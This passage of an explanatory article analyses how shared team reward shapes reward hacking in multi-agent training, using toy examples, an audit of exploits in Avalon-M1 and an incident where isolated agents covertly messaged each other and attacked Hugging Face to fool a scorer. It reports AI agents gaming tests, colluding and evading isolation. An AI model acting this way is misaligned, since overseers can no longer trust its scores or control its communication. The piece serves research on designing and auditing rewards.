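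Now suppose the robot can farm a reward of 5. Even with full sharing, it keeps 2.5, more than the 2 it gets for working. A fully shared reward favors whatever raises the team's total most, even if it exploits a flaw, and farming raises the total by 5 while working raises it by 4. The remedy is then to change the score, much as Berner and colleagues did when they deducted reward for kills that already brought a lot of gold.

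### When an exploit needs a helper

Some exploits require two agents. Suppose a gate counts every package that passes through it, including packages it has already counted. A runner robot can earn a reward of 10 by carrying the same package through repeatedly, but only while a helper robot holds a side door open. The helper receives no individual reward for this. If both robots do the intended work instead, each earns 2.

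| Team weight τ | Runner's reward from the exploit | Helper's reward from the exploit | Each robot's reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The helper's reward is 5τ, so it gets a reward from the exploit only when τ is above 0. Holding the door gives it more reward than honest work once τ is above 0.4. In terms of reward, helping with the exploit is a form of cooperation, so the earlier condition for cooperation gives the same threshold. By helping, the robot gives up g = 2 and raises its partner's reward by L = 8, so helping is better for it when the retained share s is below 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8.

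Sharing reward also makes a joint exploit easier to learn. If each robot plays its part in 1% of games, independently of the other, both do so in the same game only once in 10,000 games. At τ = 0, that rare success reinforces only the runner's behavior, whereas shared reward also reinforces the helper's.

Purely individual reward still does not reliably prevent joint exploits. The robots could take turns as runner and earn an average of 5 each, and each would keep cooperating because the other could withhold help, much as the threat of retaliation keeps prices high between selfish sellers. Other joint exploits reward both participants directly. Keeping τ at 0 would also remove a robot's reason to hold a door for a teammate making a genuine delivery.

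These predictions follow from the formula. Testing them would require training the same team on the same flawed task at several values of τ and counting each kind of exploit.

### How teams of language models inflate their scores

Zhang's May 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for teams of language models lists five ways in which such teams earn reward without doing the intended work:

| Behavior | Reward that encourages it | Remedies some designers use |
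|---|---|---|
| Starting helpers that do nothing useful | A bonus for working in parallel | Reward helpers for finishing, and phase the bonus out |
| Letting teammates do the work | One reward for the whole team | Estimate each agent's contribution |
| Padding messages | A judge's score for each message | Reward resolving a debate rather than the length of messages |
| Making redundant tool calls | A reward for each successful call | Make the reward depend on the result of the task |
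| Drifting together with the judge | A score from a model of the same family | Train the judge against a formal proof checker |

Of the five behaviors, only letting teammates do the work results from dividing reward equally. The other four result from a poor measure of progress. A higher τ could make some of these four less attractive to an individual agent, as in the farming example, but it would not fix the measure.

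The bonus for parallel work shows how hard it is to find a better measure. The simplest version counts how many helpers run at once, but when *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models that direct groups of helpers, more helpers did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but had no more speedup than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the greatest speedup with a moderate number.

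*SwarmBench* calculates speedup by adding up the time all the steps would take one after another and dividing by the time the group actually took. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it would be a risky reward. Suppose one agent can finish a task in ten minutes. If it also starts nine useless helpers that run for ten minutes each, the steps would take 100 minutes in sequence, so the measured speedup is 10 even though the helpers saved no time. Comparing the group with a single agent that does only the necessary work would avoid this, but would require extra runs. Moonshot also tracks a measure meant to separate real parallel progress from padding.

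An imperfect bonus doesn't always lead to an exploit. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trains a single model to split its reasoning into parallel threads and rewards it for speed. Its developers saw no clear evidence that the model created redundant threads to inflate that reward. They had kept the bonus small and capped it, so that getting the right answer mattered more, and they limited each attempt to 40,000 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model had also learned from examples how to divide a problem sensibly. The developers did not remove these precautions one at a time, so any of them could explain the result.

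Avalon-M1's penalty for unfilled positions carries a similar risk, because an organization can avoid the penalty by hiring a specialist and giving it nothing to do. The time limit and the communication burden of a larger team probably do little to discourage this when the specialist stays idle.

Adding rewards to guide a team can also give it more to exploit. Zhang notes that when a reward combines task success with scores for reasoning steps, tool calls and a judge's opinion, the team can exploit any of the four, and only task success is checked against a known answer. In the studies Zhang surveys, methods with many reward terms tended to report smaller improvements than methods with few. Zhang treats exploitation as a hypothesis for this difference, because the studies used different tasks and baselines. In all the surveyed methods, designers set the weights on the reward terms by hand,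 and none adjusts them automatically during training.

### What the Avalon-M1 audit found

Zarov and colleagues searched for exploits throughout the training of Avalon-M1. Every one to three days, they examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions from its 147 environments, looking for suspicious clusters of identical scores and reconstructing what the three best sessions in each environment had produced. They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, but many of the fixes repaired crashes and broken tasks rather than exploitable flaws.

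The table gives the number of environments that needed at least one fix for each kind of reward hack. Some environments had several kinds.

| Flaw | Example | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer | A failed submission returns the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| One fixed answer scores well | A graphics driver reports every program as faulty | 16 |
| The program passes its work to an existing tool | A server "written in Rust" starts a Python server | 15 |
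| The solution is available nearby | A project's version history contains the correction | 14 |
| The reward favors the wrong behavior | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| The program stores the answers | A compiler looks up the outputs of known test programs | 2 |

The third flaw let agents that were asked to build a program from scratch build one that relied on software already on the machine. Zarov and colleagues call this delegation, though it doesn't involve agents assigning work to one another. One C compiler produced code that called the standard compiler, gcc. A Python version of git, the version-control program, left merging to an existing tool. The protection that should have stopped the Rust server from starting Python had never worked. Zarov and colleagues now check a program's source code and how it is built, in addition to restricting what it can do when it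 runs.

The graphics driver shows how a better score can remove an exploit. In 93% of the visible test cases for one of its functions, the correct response was to report a faulty program. A driver that always did so accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which were between 0.71 and 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. For tasks that involve telling valid inputs from invalid ones, Zarov and colleagues adopted a measure called Youden's J:

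J = (share of valid inputs accepted) + (share of invalid inputs rejected) − 1

A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, one that guesses at random averages 0, and a perfect program gets 1. This correction works at any team weight because it removes the reward for the exploit before rewards are divided.

When one exploit was blocked, agents often switched to another. In one set of programming tasks, Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the project's history. In 24 of the next 66 sessions they audited, agents downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

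### How a shared advantage spreads an exploit

Avalon-M1's collective reward affects which agents learn from an exploit. In the compiler task, one agent stored the outputs of the known test programs in a table, and the resulting compiler scored 1,247. The best honest score was 289. If one of 16 attempts uses such a table and the other 15 all score 289, the attempt with the table has an advantage of about 3.9 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.26.

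Every agent in that organization gets the advantage of 3.9, including a teammate that worked on something unrelated and a reviewer that objected. Training also makes the best honest work slightly less likely. With individual credit, only the agent that built the table might have received the large advantage, but training would have reinforced its exploit just as strongly.

The audit doesn't show whether collective reward made exploits more common. It counts affected environments rather than how often agents used each exploit, and Zarov and colleagues did not train an organization with individual rewards. A single agent could have carried out most of the exploits in the table. About a fifth of the training attempts used a single agent, so comparing how often single agents and organizations exploited the same environment would be a useful first step. That comparison would need to adjust for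 the amount of work, because larger organizations do more per attempt and so have more chances to discover a flaw.

### Teams can cheat more for other reasons

Agents in a team can behave differently from a single agent even when their training reward stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this with programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

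Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% did so in the first round. The teams' shared record of accepted and rejected code was still empty then, so no agent could have copied a teammate.

The researchers traced the first-round increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When they gave that sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Experiments that compare individual and team reward need to keep such wording the same, or researchers could mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of sharing reward.

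Exploits can also pass between agents after training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), small models that had learned to exploit programming tests led stronger models to do the same through shared code and memory. Some exploits survived a step meant to select the best of several solutions. A team's behavior can thus depend on rewards that only one member trained on, and setting τ for the current team would not undo what that member had learned.

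### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents jointly trying to defeat a scoring system occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

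The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI found 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents also put a lot of effort into getting around a check of their methods that OpenAI had not put in place.

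Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, much as the helper in the earlier example gives up its own reward so that a teammate can gain. This doesn't show that the agents had trained on shared reward. METR describes agents recruiting others that had little of their budget left or that believed they had already disqualified themselves, and an agent with no chance of passing loses nothing by helping. Agents that helped develop a general way to fool the scorer could also have benefited from it themselves. Some agents also reasoned that they should help their peers.

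The main model in OpenAI's published information about training was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. In some training tasks, it earned reward for cheating. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behavior.

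Training also reinforced improvised communication. In rare cases, agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another in shared systems even when they had no official tool for collaborating. OpenAI believes this began as a habit carried over from tasks where they had such a tool and working together was useful. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply.

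Neither METR nor OpenAI says whether the collaborating agents received individual rewards, a team reward or a mixture during training, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale to exploit a scoring system, but it can't show whether shared reward made them more likely to do so.
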